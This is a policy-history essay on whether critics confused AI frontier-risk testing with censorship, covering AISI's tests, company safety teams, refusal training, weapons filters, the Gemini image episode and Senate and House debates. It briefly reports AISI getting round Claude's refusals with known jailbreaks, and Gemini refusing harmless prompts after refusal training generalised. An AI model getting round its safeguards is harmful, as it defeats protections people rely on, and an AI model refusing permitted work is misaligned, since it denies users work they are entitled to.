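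The test of Claude's safeguards came closest to a test of speech, because it measured whether the model would refuse requests. AISI tried publicly known tricks for getting round the refusals, and they worked in most cases. AISI was checking rules that Anthropic had already adopted, and the rest of the evaluation dealt with dangerous abilities. A critic who distrusts all refusals could still object that the government was helping a company make its model say less.

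Chau's complaint about AISI's secrecy still has some force. The institute published results, but the public could not see all of its communication with the companies, and staff could have raised political bias in a meeting without it appearing in the published list of tests. By the end of 2024, though, the burden of proof was on anyone who said that AISI audited models for their politics, because that claim contradicted the only detailed public record of what the institute tested.

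AISI's legal position was a bigger problem than its tests, because it had no statute of its own. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give it one, by voice vote and with the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker among the sponsors, but Congress never enacted it. The institute, which tested models for help with pathogens and cyberattacks, therefore depended on Biden's order. In its platform that same July, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

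## How AI companies organised and trained for safety

Few people read executive orders, but by early 2024 a great many had had a chatbot refuse a request. The companies that trained chatbots to refuse also tested their models for weapons risk, and they called both kinds of work safety. In 2023 different people mostly did the two kinds of work, though many critics assumed otherwise, and some of the teams later moved closer together. The critics had a better case about training, because companies used the same process from the start to teach models how to handle both slurs and pathogens.

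### The teams

OpenAI separated its different kinds of safety work most clearly. By the end of 2023 it had three safety teams, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness assessed the most powerful models for catastrophic risk, and Superalignment studied how to control future systems more capable than people. Safety Systems came closest to content moderation. Its tasks included protecting users' privacy and, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, trying to stop models from giving false information. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that Preparedness had four people that December and hoped to grow to 15 or 20, about the size of the other two teams.

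In public, though, OpenAI presented all this as one effort. When it announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it said it took seriously "the full spectrum of safety risks related to AI", nearly the phrase Harris used in London days later. In December, the team's head told a Senate forum that catastrophic risk was only one part of the company's "overall approach to safety and alignment", then listed the other parts, starting with bias (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). OpenAI therefore told senators that reducing bias was part of safety and alignment, although different people did the work.

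OpenAI dissolved its separate Superalignment team in May 2024 and disbanded that team's successor in February 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems from 2024 to July 2026, was responsible for alignment, the reward systems used to teach a model when to refuse, and tests of dangerous capabilities. When he left, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president in charge of both research and safety.

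A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denied. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Whichever account is right, OpenAI still has specialists in weapons and hacking, and they now work under someone who also helped develop its method of teaching models what to refuse. The company also had a separate head of ethics, but she left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

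Google merged more than OpenAI did, but the merger critics cite most often didn't involve frontier risk. Albergotti reported that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety. This combined equity work with content moderation, as many conservatives already suspected the big technology companies of doing. Nobody moved a team working on weapons or loss of control into the same department.

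The merger that involved frontier risk happened at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. On 21 February 2024 TechCrunch reported that DeepMind had formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. It would work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and build safeguards for the current Gemini models. According to Best of AI's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024), a summary of that story, the safeguards were meant to prevent bad medical advice, protect children and stop AI from amplifying "bias and other injustices". Anca Dragan led both kinds of work. In April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would also move to DeepMind, to be nearer the people building the models.

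Google has since undone part of this. In 2026 it decided to move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some members feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers and asked to join research teams that were staying, but managers refused. Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes.

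Meta mostly folded its ethics teams into product groups. In September 2022 it closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team* (2022) reported. Meta also had a Responsible AI division, and one of its jobs was to curb the Facebook algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Meta broke up the division in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the generative AI group, Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* reported. None of these changes put bias experts in charge of frontier risk. Meta didn't publish a framework for cyber, chemical and biological risks until February 2025.

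Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, covered only catastrophic risk. A separate usage policy covered hate speech, harassment and fraud, but it also banned weapons development, so the staff who enforced it had to look out for both content harms and catastrophic risks.

The claim that companies merged these concerns is therefore wrong for OpenAI in 2023 and for Anthropic's policies, but right for DeepMind from February 2024. Even at DeepMind, the arrangement is stronger evidence that the work shared a department than that it had a common purpose.

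### From a content policy to a refusal

The overlap was much closer in training. Researchers concerned about the long-term control of AI, including Paul Christiano, later of AISI, helped invent the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies found that it worked on almost anything they didn't want a chatbot to say.

Suppose that one user asks for a racist joke and another asks for help with making a dangerous pathogen. A company that wants its model to refuse both would typically proceed like this:

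1. Staff write a content policy that sorts requests into categories. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI's simplified example has four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The joke belongs under hate speech, and the pathogen would fit best under criminal advice.
2. People or AI models rate possible answers. For its Llama 2 model, Meta asked annotators to write prompts that might provoke bad answers, compare several responses and pick the safest according to written guidelines. An annotator would prefer a refusal to the joke, and a refusal to the laboratory instructions.
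3. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). If a refusal scores 2 and the joke scores −1, the difference is 3 and the predicted chance is about 95%. The figures for the pathogen request could be identical.
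4. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Eventually the chatbot declines both requests.

By the third step, most of the differences between the two requests have disappeared. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described risk categories that ranged from terrorism to discrimination to unqualified financial advice, and it trained one safety reward model on the annotators' choices. The model gives each answer a single score, which indicates to the training algorithm that an answer was bad, but not whether it might have offended someone or helped to start an epidemic.

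Some research labels combined even more kinds of harm. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including terrorism, adult content and misinformation about ethics, and could label it "safe" only if it raised no concern in any of them.

AI raters don't change the basic design. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its Gemini models, says the company used a recipe "loosely inspired" by that method. Google listed about 20 types of harm and gave a language model versions of its content policy to use when revising answers and choosing between them. The policy covered hate speech and instructions for making weapons. It also required Gemini to stay neutral on controversial subjects such as elections, so part of the safety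 training was meant to prevent political bias.

However, engineers didn't treat every sensitive request alike. Under OpenAI's example policy, a model could refuse, give a more careful and specialised response, or comply. It might comply with a request to classify a text about hateful material, because classifying such a text is different from writing one.

Users saw none of this sorting. *Safe LoRA* (2024) measured refusals automatically with a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "unethical". Its combined list of subjects that OpenAI and Meta prohibited had 11 entries, including hate, malware, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, but no separate entry for weapons. Someone reading the rules to learn what the companies meant by safety would have come across political campaigning before anything about pathogens.

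OpenAI revised the method for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its older training depended heavily on how a request was worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the example of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. An earlier model, o3, answered it in full, but refused when the user asked for the same facts in a slightly more suspicious way. The new training judges the answer instead. Its reward is

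*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a detailed pathogen protocol might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A general explanation of how laboratories prevent accidents might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer what help it can within the rules.

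This rewards the model for doing more than apologising, and each category has its own written standard. But a blatantly racist joke and usable instructions for a weapon can still both receive the lowest possible reward, because Yuan and colleagues assigned *s* = 0 to any "severe or definitive" violation. They also tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users that mixed biology and hacking with erotica, hate speech and private data, and reported the results as "safety". Jain, who now oversees OpenAI's work on weapons risk, co-wrote the paper.

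### Capability thresholds and weapons filters

Teaching a model to refuse doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the refusal. That danger differs between racist jokes and pathogens, because any decent language model can produce a racist joke, but only some could give a would-be attacker much more help than a textbook.

OpenAI (2023) set four levels of weapons risk in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which had no such scale for offensive jokes. A "low" model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A "medium" one gives meaningful help to experts. At "high", someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could make a known threat, or an expert could develop a new one. At "critical", anyone could make a known threat, or an expert could create something comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. OpenAI promised to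 release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any model that remained critical. Testers would also examine versions without safeguards that they had trained for misuse.

Google also tested separately for dangerous capabilities and bias. Its experts judged how accurate Gemini's answers were to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and whether a non-expert could act on them. For chemistry, the company used more than 360 questions with fixed answers. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophe. For bias, it used standard sets of questions about stereotypes and found an average score close to zero, where 1 would mean that a model always reinforced the stereotype. Google ran its content tests on every version that went into a product, but tested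 for dangerous capabilities only on certain versions with new or greater abilities. Although the tests were separate, *Gemini* reports both sets of results under the heading "Safety Evaluations".

OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI said that a model as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece would significantly aid "biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns", and ordinary scams. It rated such a model "medium", which meant the company could still release it, so the framework didn't restrict biased journalism. But including get-out-the-vote campaigns in a document about catastrophe was careless, and anyone looking for a link between frontier risk and political speech could have found one there. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

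A month later Anthropic built the separation into a product. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers as they appear and block those that seem to help with such weapons. OpenAI introduced comparable monitoring for biology that summer. The pathogen request now had to get past both the model's training and a dedicated filter. Anthropic's classifiers weren't designed to block the racist joke, so Claude's response to it still depended on how the company had trained the model.

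Meta's Llama Guard is a model that developers can use to screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. *R-Judge* (2024) lists six categories for the first version, including "Violence & Hate" and "Guns & Illegal Weapons", and eleven for its successor, with separate entries for "Hate" and "Indiscriminate Weapons". Meta had made the categories more precise, but a single classifier still covered all of them.

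In 2026 the separation is fairly strong in capability tests and in filters such as Anthropic's, but weak in refusal training and management. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists one team that assesses frontier risk, another that works on loss of control, and a third, called Mitigations, whose work includes refusal training and banning accounts. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes a single DeepMind forum that approves model releases, so the same executives decide how to act on the specialists' findings, even if the specialists reach them independently.

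### Gemini's pictures

At the start of February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate pictures of people. About three weeks later, people across the country were mocking its pictures, which included Black founding fathers. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got soldiers of several races, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also reported pictures of Black Vikings, and that the system apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the generation of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

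The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Google's search business, blamed two faults in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range made no sense. Second, the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it mistook for sensitive ones. Raghavan said the company had never wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

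Raghavan's explanation is plausible but incomplete. He didn't say who chose the tuning, how it worked, or why nobody at Google had tested the feature by asking for a picture of George Washington before the launch. He said the company had also tuned it to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people, so Google had handled equity and content harms together, as conservatives said. His account of the excessive caution also fits a known weakness of refusal training, in which a model taught to avoid some requests starts refusing others that resemble them. The episode did not involve frontier risk, but the pictures spread in the same week that TechCrunch reported on DeepMind's new safety organisation, which was responsible for both advanced AI and bias.

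### Did the White House cause it?

Two months later, Chau blamed Biden's executive order for the episode in The Federalist. He wrote that Google had published a paper documenting how it deliberately gave Gemini a "far-left, anti-white ideology", and that the paper cited the order as "outlining" the standards used to build the team responsible.

He apparently meant Google's technical report on Gemini, which cites the order in a passage about outside testers. Google said it had chosen independent groups with expertise in areas that included those outlined in the White House commitments, the executive order and the declaration from Britain's summit. The areas were autonomous replication, weapons, cyberattacks, and societal risks such as unfair portrayals of groups and a lack of neutrality. The passage doesn't describe how Google set up a team or tuned a model. The outside groups tested a version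 of Gemini Ultra that had already been through safety training, whereas the pictures came from a different model, Imagen 2.

Chau could have made a better argument from the same report. In it, Google said that it had tested Gemini Advanced, the version of the app with its most capable model, for "safety, accountability, and inclusion", and that it considered gender, age and ethnicity when choosing people for some of its data work. Those passages support the charge that Google pursued diversity as part of preparing its products, but not the charge that Washington made it do so.

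Chau's vaguer claim, that the administration could influence companies through informal pressure without any law, is harder to dismiss. Google used the White House's documents to choose its testers, and when Pichai announced the changes to the responsibility teams in April 2024, he began by reminding employees that Google had "committed to a set of measures" with other companies the year before. The promises evidently mattered to how the company explained its decisions, but Pichai wrote this two months after the pictures appeared.

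The House Judiciary Committee, then under Republican control, said only that Google's compliance with what the White House wanted "may have" been the cause, in a staff report in December 2024. The committee could demand documents and testimony, and its majority would have wanted to publish any instruction from an official, so the hedge suggests that it didn't have one. Its evidence cannot rule out pressure in conversations that nobody wrote down.

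A Google employee's testimony to the committee makes the theory even less likely. The employee said that Google was already meeting all the voluntary commitments except external testing. If so, Google was already working on bias when it signed, and the commitments can't explain why it began. The testimony also fits the technical report, where Google mentioned the White House in connection with external testing. But an employee might want to play down the government's influence, and a company that already values diversity might go too far in promoting it to please an administration that values it too.

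Google had its own reasons, however. It had listed avoiding unfair bias among its AI principles since 2018, before the Biden administration. OpenAI had also adjusted pictures of people in this way before Google did. In July 2022, almost three months before the White House published the AI Bill of Rights, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed its image generator to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The most likely explanation for Gemini's pictures is that Google shared this aim, applied it clumsily and released the feature without enough testing. The White House may have encouraged the aim, but there is no good evidence that it caused the pictures.

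### What users could reasonably believe

People who work on AI safety have argued about whether the critics were confused. Some say they weren't, because Claude would refuse both to write a sexual story and to explain how to make a plague, and would give the same justification each time. Others reply that the employees who write content rules are usually not the ones who study loss of control. That is mostly true, but customers deal only with the chatbot, and one training process had taught it to refuse both requests, often in the same words.

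Users therefore had good reason to believe that a single safety apparatus decided what a chatbot would say. They would have needed more evidence to conclude that the companies tested models for weapons risks in order to police opinions, and what the companies published suggested otherwise. OpenAI's thresholds and Google's results concerned what a model could help someone do. But companies run those tests before release, and customers can't see them in the product, so an ordinary customer would have had to look for them. Most customers knew AI safety from chatbots' refusals and, after February 2024, from Gemini's images.

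## Whether the critics could see the difference

Ordinary chatbot users had little reason to find out what AISI tested, but members of Congress had staff to find out for them. The members' words and votes under Biden are therefore better evidence of what leading critics knew. Some clearly knew that frontier risk was a separate matter. In July 2024 three Republican senators voted to rescind Biden's executive order, and a few minutes later their committee approved a bill, which all three had sponsored, that would give AISI a permanent legal basis. Other critics described nearly everything done in the name of AI safety as censorship, and their reasons are harder to establish.

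### Ted Cruz's two complaints

Cruz opposed federal regulation of AI before Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. The month before, he warned that fear of a new technology could lead to a rush to regulate and make the United States less competitive against China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*.

By the next summer Cruz had a second complaint. In his opening statement at a hearing on 11 July 2024, which he published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he said that officials' talk of the need to stop "bias", "misinformation" or "discrimination" in AI was "code for 'speech police.'" Earlier in the statement he had accused the administration of relying on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" to justify a system of federal control.

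Cruz thought warnings of doom were false, but he didn't claim they were disguised calls for censorship. He kept the charge of censorship for talk of bias, misinformation and discrimination, where it fits much better. The two complaints shared only his fear that federal officials would gain power over AI companies.

### The committee session of 31 July 2024

Twenty days later the committee met to vote on 33 bills, about ten of them on AI. The committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, and the Republican Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill to authorise AISI. Its other Republican sponsors were Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

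As introduced in April, the bill gave AISI only voluntary functions, such as testing models and writing guidelines. Its definition of red-teaming closely followed the one in Biden's order, with one interesting change. The order had listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for, while the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) has only "harmful outputs". The omission looks deliberate, and it removed the word that could have turned a security test into a test for bias. The sponsors didn't confine AISI to frontier risk, though. They also wanted it to write guidelines on labelling synthetic content and on protecting privacy and other rights. (The committee later replaced this text with a substitute.)

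Cruz argued in his opening statement that the whole agenda was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In the prepared text, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the danger of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the new bureaucracy. He mocked the idea that this bureaucracy would stop disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". But he gave a separate reason for dismissing existential dangers, saying that they were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage.

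There was some evidence for his theory. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week. Cantwell considered the breadth of support a strength, because the campaign group Public Knowledge and the defence contractor Palantir had signed the same letter. Cruz saw praise from big companies as a symptom of the problem.

Cruz also named two risks that he thought Congress could address immediately: cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which AISI would test for that autumn, and fake explicit images of real people. His own Take It Down Act, which the committee approved the same day, would make platforms remove such images when a victim complained. So he accepted part of the concern about frontier risk and supported one fairly strict rule on content, and he evidently didn't regard every limit on what AI produces as censorship.

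Cruz was less careful when he spoke about AISI itself. While arguing for an amendment against environmental assessments of AI, he quoted the entries on misinformation, environmental impacts and "historical, societal and systemic biases" from the profile of twelve generative AI risks that NIST had published less than a week earlier. According to the transcript Forbes published with its video of the session, he then called AISI "radical" and complained that White House political staff and people from the large technology companies were in charge of it. He said the bill would give AISI a permanent place in law and let it turn NIST's framework into the national standard for AI rules.

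Cruz's quotations were accurate but left out weapons, the first item on NIST's list. The remark about who ran AISI had some basis, since its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, and Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI. The claim about its powers was wrong. Cantwell had told the committee earlier that morning that the bill imposed no new requirements on companies. AISI was connected to NIST's list, because it was part of NIST and the original bill directed it to build on the framework. But when Cruz called AISI radical, he had equity and climate policy in mind and did not mention its work on weapons or cyberattacks.

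Next he moved to rescind the executive order. Cantwell objected that the order wasn't in the bill, and the amendment failed by 14 votes to 12, with Young, Wicker and Blackburn voting for repeal. Cruz then proposed that no agency's agreement with a foreign government on overseeing private AI should take effect until both houses of Congress had approved it. He complained that AISI's agreement with its British counterpart had come with "almost zero public details". This time Young was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats, and the amendment failed by 15 to 11. The committee then approved the AISI bill by voice vote.

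The votes on repeal show that a senator could reject Biden's order and still want the institute. They are weaker evidence than they look, because the amendment was bound to fail and a Republican could support it without political risk. Young's vote on foreign agreements is stronger evidence, because he broke with his party to preserve AISI's freedom to work with institutes abroad.

A week later, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office issued an announcement from Nashville, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024). She said that the bill would make sure the government "helps, rather than hinders, technological advancement", and that AI could help to detect fentanyl and secure the border. She probably wouldn't have publicized the bill at home if she had expected Tennessee's conservatives to associate "AI Safety Institute" with censorship. Still, she promoted it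 as a matter of innovation and security, and didn't use the word "safety" in her own remarks.

The clearest argument between Republicans that morning was about whether a different bill threatened free speech. John Thune had written it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and it would have placed binding duties on organisations that used AI for especially important decisions. Cruz said it could help the administration to pursue policies that "the radical left wishes to use to censor speech". Thune replied that the bill did not draw on Biden's order, which he called "the wrong approach", and that it was a practical alternative.

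Thune's bill covered AI that made decisions about credit, jobs and health care, as well as AI in critical infrastructure. Cruz proposed an amendment limiting enforcement to the systems "tied to our nation's security", which would have kept the part nearest to frontier risk and removed the part nearest to equity. This is the best evidence that he understood the difference, though he didn't fight hard for the amendment and let it fail on a voice vote.

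Other Republicans differed on which AI rules amounted to censorship. Eric Schmitt of Missouri tried to stop the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, from making rules on AI in political advertising, because he thought they would censor political speech just before an election. Klobuchar answered with examples of fakes that had already hurt both parties, including a false image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci and a robocall in Biden's voice. She pointed out that Josh Hawley, Missouri's other Republican senator, was sponsoring a bill with her to ban such deepfakes. Schmitt objected to a rule that did concern political speech, and he didn't extend his objection to AISI.

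### The amendment against equity guidance

Cruz did win one important change to the AISI bill. The amendment, which Transformer quoted, required the president to prohibit any federal action, rule or guidance calling for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way" or for developers to "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". MeriTalk reported that the ban also covered guidance suggesting that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Cantwell accepted the amendment, and the committee attached it without debate.

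The amendment's wording singles out equity fairly precisely. It would not have affected a biologist testing whether a model could help make a pathogen. Whoever drafted it could therefore distinguish equity provisions from weapons tests, and Cruz was asking the committee to make the same distinction.

But he still opposed AISI after the change. According to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), he also tried to remove the provision that established the institute. Another of his amendments would have replaced the whole bill, and Axios reported that it included a ten-year moratorium on the regulations in Biden's order and the AI Bill of Rights. If equity had been his main objection to AISI, a ban on equity guidance should have satisfied him. He may have doubted that officials would obey the ban. More likely, he objected to any federal body for AI, as his talk of regulatory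 capture suggests.

His colleagues didn't seem to find AISI especially alarming. The Senate Commerce Committee's official results (2024) show that the AISI bill passed by voice vote, while a bill to give researchers computing power and data needed a recorded vote and passed 19 to 7.

The bargain over equity was less solid than it appeared. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats, quoted by IT Brew, said Cantwell had accepted the amendment to avoid giving Cruz a platform, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of data science at Brown University, thought the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill and gutted the executive order and OMB's guidance. He had a point about its reach. A clause meant only to keep AISI out of equity policy could have been limited to AISI, but this one applied to every agency, including those that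 use AI to decide who receives a benefit.

### The House Judiciary Committee's argument

In December 2024 staff of the House Judiciary Committee made the most elaborate case that testing AI models was part of a censorship programme. They had previously investigated social media. The committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) summarises the findings they published that May, which described a months-long White House campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon suppress posts, videos and books. By the end of 2021, the staff said, the companies had changed their rules in direct response to White House criticism.

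An earlier inquiry, in February, had concerned AI more directly. Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the House, recalled in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that it examined National Science Foundation grants for tools that could censor online speech "at scale". She called the December staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the follow-up, but its subject was different. The grants were for software that would use AI to judge what people posted, whereas the report described the government as trying to control what AI models themselves would say.

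The staff arranged their evidence as a timeline, placing guidance on bias beside the agreements that let AISI test companies' models. They presented both as steps in one "coercive scheme" and predicted that companies would be able to release only models that met the government's "censorship demands".

For that prediction to come true, three things would have had to happen:

1. AISI would have had to include political or social speech in its tests.
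2. The government would have needed a way to stop the release of a model that failed.
3. Officials would have had to use it for that purpose.

The public record in December 2024 contradicted the first condition, because AISI's published tests had covered dangerous abilities and safeguards. The law did not meet the second condition either, because the testing was voluntary and nobody could block a release.

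The staff had an answer to the second point. They had spent two years arguing that officials can coerce a company without any law, because a company that fears regulators will do what they ask. Pre-release access to a model would give officials a good opportunity to make such requests. This is a reasonable worry about the future, and a few weeks of harmless tests can't refute it. But a timeline shows only the order of events. To show a scheme, the staff needed an example of an official using AISI's access to request a change in a model's answers about politics. Even about Gemini's pictures, they had claimed only what "may have" happened.

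The critics' best evidence was a British government statement that listed bias and misinformation among the concerns of Britain's AI Safety Institute, AISI's closest partner. That is fair evidence that the British institute defined safety broadly, and a cautious reader could ask whether its priorities would influence joint tests, though so far they hadn't.

The Judiciary staff didn't speak for all Republicans in Congress. The day before their report came out on 18 December, a bipartisan group of House members published more than 150 findings and recommendations on AI, including guardrails to protect Americans and national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). On 18 December, Cantwell formally sent the AISI bill to the full Senate with its Republican sponsors still on it.

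### The Republican platform and Andreessen's meetings

The Republican platform of July 2024 dealt with AI in two sentences. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's order, and in the second, to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" in its place. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz read the passage aloud in a conversation quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, and Horowitz thought it sounded like a good plan.

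The platform doesn't call tests for weapons risk censorship, and it mentions neither AISI nor weapons. It treats the order as a whole and offers free speech as the alternative, so a voter would naturally have assumed that the whole order threatened free speech. We can't tell from two sentences whether the drafters had read section 4.2 and ignored it or had never looked at it.

Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials in 2024 became well known only after the election. In late November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the administration had wanted to control AI through regulatory capture. Rogan asked what you do after leaving a meeting like that. "You endorse Donald Trump", Andreessen replied, in a clip that Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024) reproduced. TechCrunch (2024) reported that he later said officials had told his firm "flat out"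 not to fund AI start-ups.

Andreessen had sounded milder in the conversation with Horowitz, where he complained that people in the White House were sure start-ups wouldn't matter and only a few companies would be able to field big models. That is a forecast about the market, whereas "don't fund AI startups" is closer to a threat. Perhaps he held back before the election. Or perhaps an official predicted that training the largest models would soon cost more than a start-up could afford, and Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, mistook the prediction for a plan.

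Nobody has settled which account is right. TechCrunch pointed out that it wasn't known how the officials remembered the discussions, or even who they were, and that the administration's public actions were less drastic. In TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had been in meetings with officials and other companies but disputed that they had planned to leave AI to two or three firms. Both men had an interest in the answer, since OpenAI would have been one of the favoured firms and Andreessen's firm had invested in rivals such as xAI and Mistral.

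Andreessen's account, even if entirely accurate, is about who would be allowed to build AI and contains little about equity or offensive speech. The meetings also can't have started his distrust, because he had already told Rogan in July 2023, a month after his essay on AI, that the government was "very much hating the tech companies" and wanted to damage them, Fortune (2023) reported. He added that the same officials talked very differently once China came up. So he knew that Washington also saw AI as a national security matter, and he had noticed that he got on better with officials when they saw it that way.

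### Three explanations

Critics who linked AI safety to censorship may have sincerely inferred the link from the earlier fights over social media, chosen it as a useful line of attack, or not looked closely. We would expect them to behave somewhat differently in each case.

| Explanation | A critic would probably | A critic would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere inference | Cite past pressure on social media companies, and distrust even a body that tests only for weapons | Drop the suspicion because early tests had nothing to do with speech |
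| Political tactics | Quote whatever sounds worst, and repeat the charge after winning concessions | Volunteer that the same officials also work on weapons |
| Inattention | Make factual mistakes, including some that don't help the argument | Discuss particular clauses or tests |

Sincere inference best explains the Judiciary report. Its staff had investigated social media first, and they applied the same theory of informal pressure to AI. They also knew about the testing agreements and had found the British statement, so inattention is a poor explanation. Sincere inference also fits Schmitt, who as Missouri's attorney general had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Conservatives who thought officials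 had got away with it had an honest reason to expect them to try again.

The best statement of this reasoning is the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which Cruz's staff wrote in 2025, when he chaired the committee and Biden had left office. It describes how Congress unanimously created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, in a law Trump signed, to protect things like power grids and government networks. Protecting election systems was part of the job. In the staff's account, CISA moved from there to worrying about false claims about elections, and then to passing complaints about Americans' posts to the platforms, known as "switchboarding". The staff warned that AI bodies could make a similar shift, and asked Congress for protections to stop CAISI, as AISI was by then called, "from curtailing speech in the name of addressing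 so-called harms".

This argument depends on CISA having been a real security agency, with a narrow task and support from both parties, that changed. It doesn't confuse weapons with speech. Someone who believes it will distrust a narrow institute almost as much as a broad one. AISI's tests of whether models kept refusing forbidden requests could even have been a first step in the same direction. But the staff generalised from one agency, and most security agencies don't end up monitoring social media posts. They also wrote the argument more than a year after Cruz called AISI radical, so it may not be what he was thinking in July 2024.

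Several of Cruz's own statements look more like tactics. He took three of the twelve entries in NIST's profile and skipped the first. He said that the AISI bill would create a power to regulate shortly after its author had explained that it wouldn't. In September, after his ban on equity guidance had been attached to the bill, he still told RAND that companies would answer to "woke AI 'safety' standards". None of this proves that he lied. He isn't known to have described a weapons test correctly and then called the same test censorship, and the order left NIST room to ask for bias tests. Politicians also tend to choose arguments that they both find useful and believe. But he had enough information to give a fairer account than he did.

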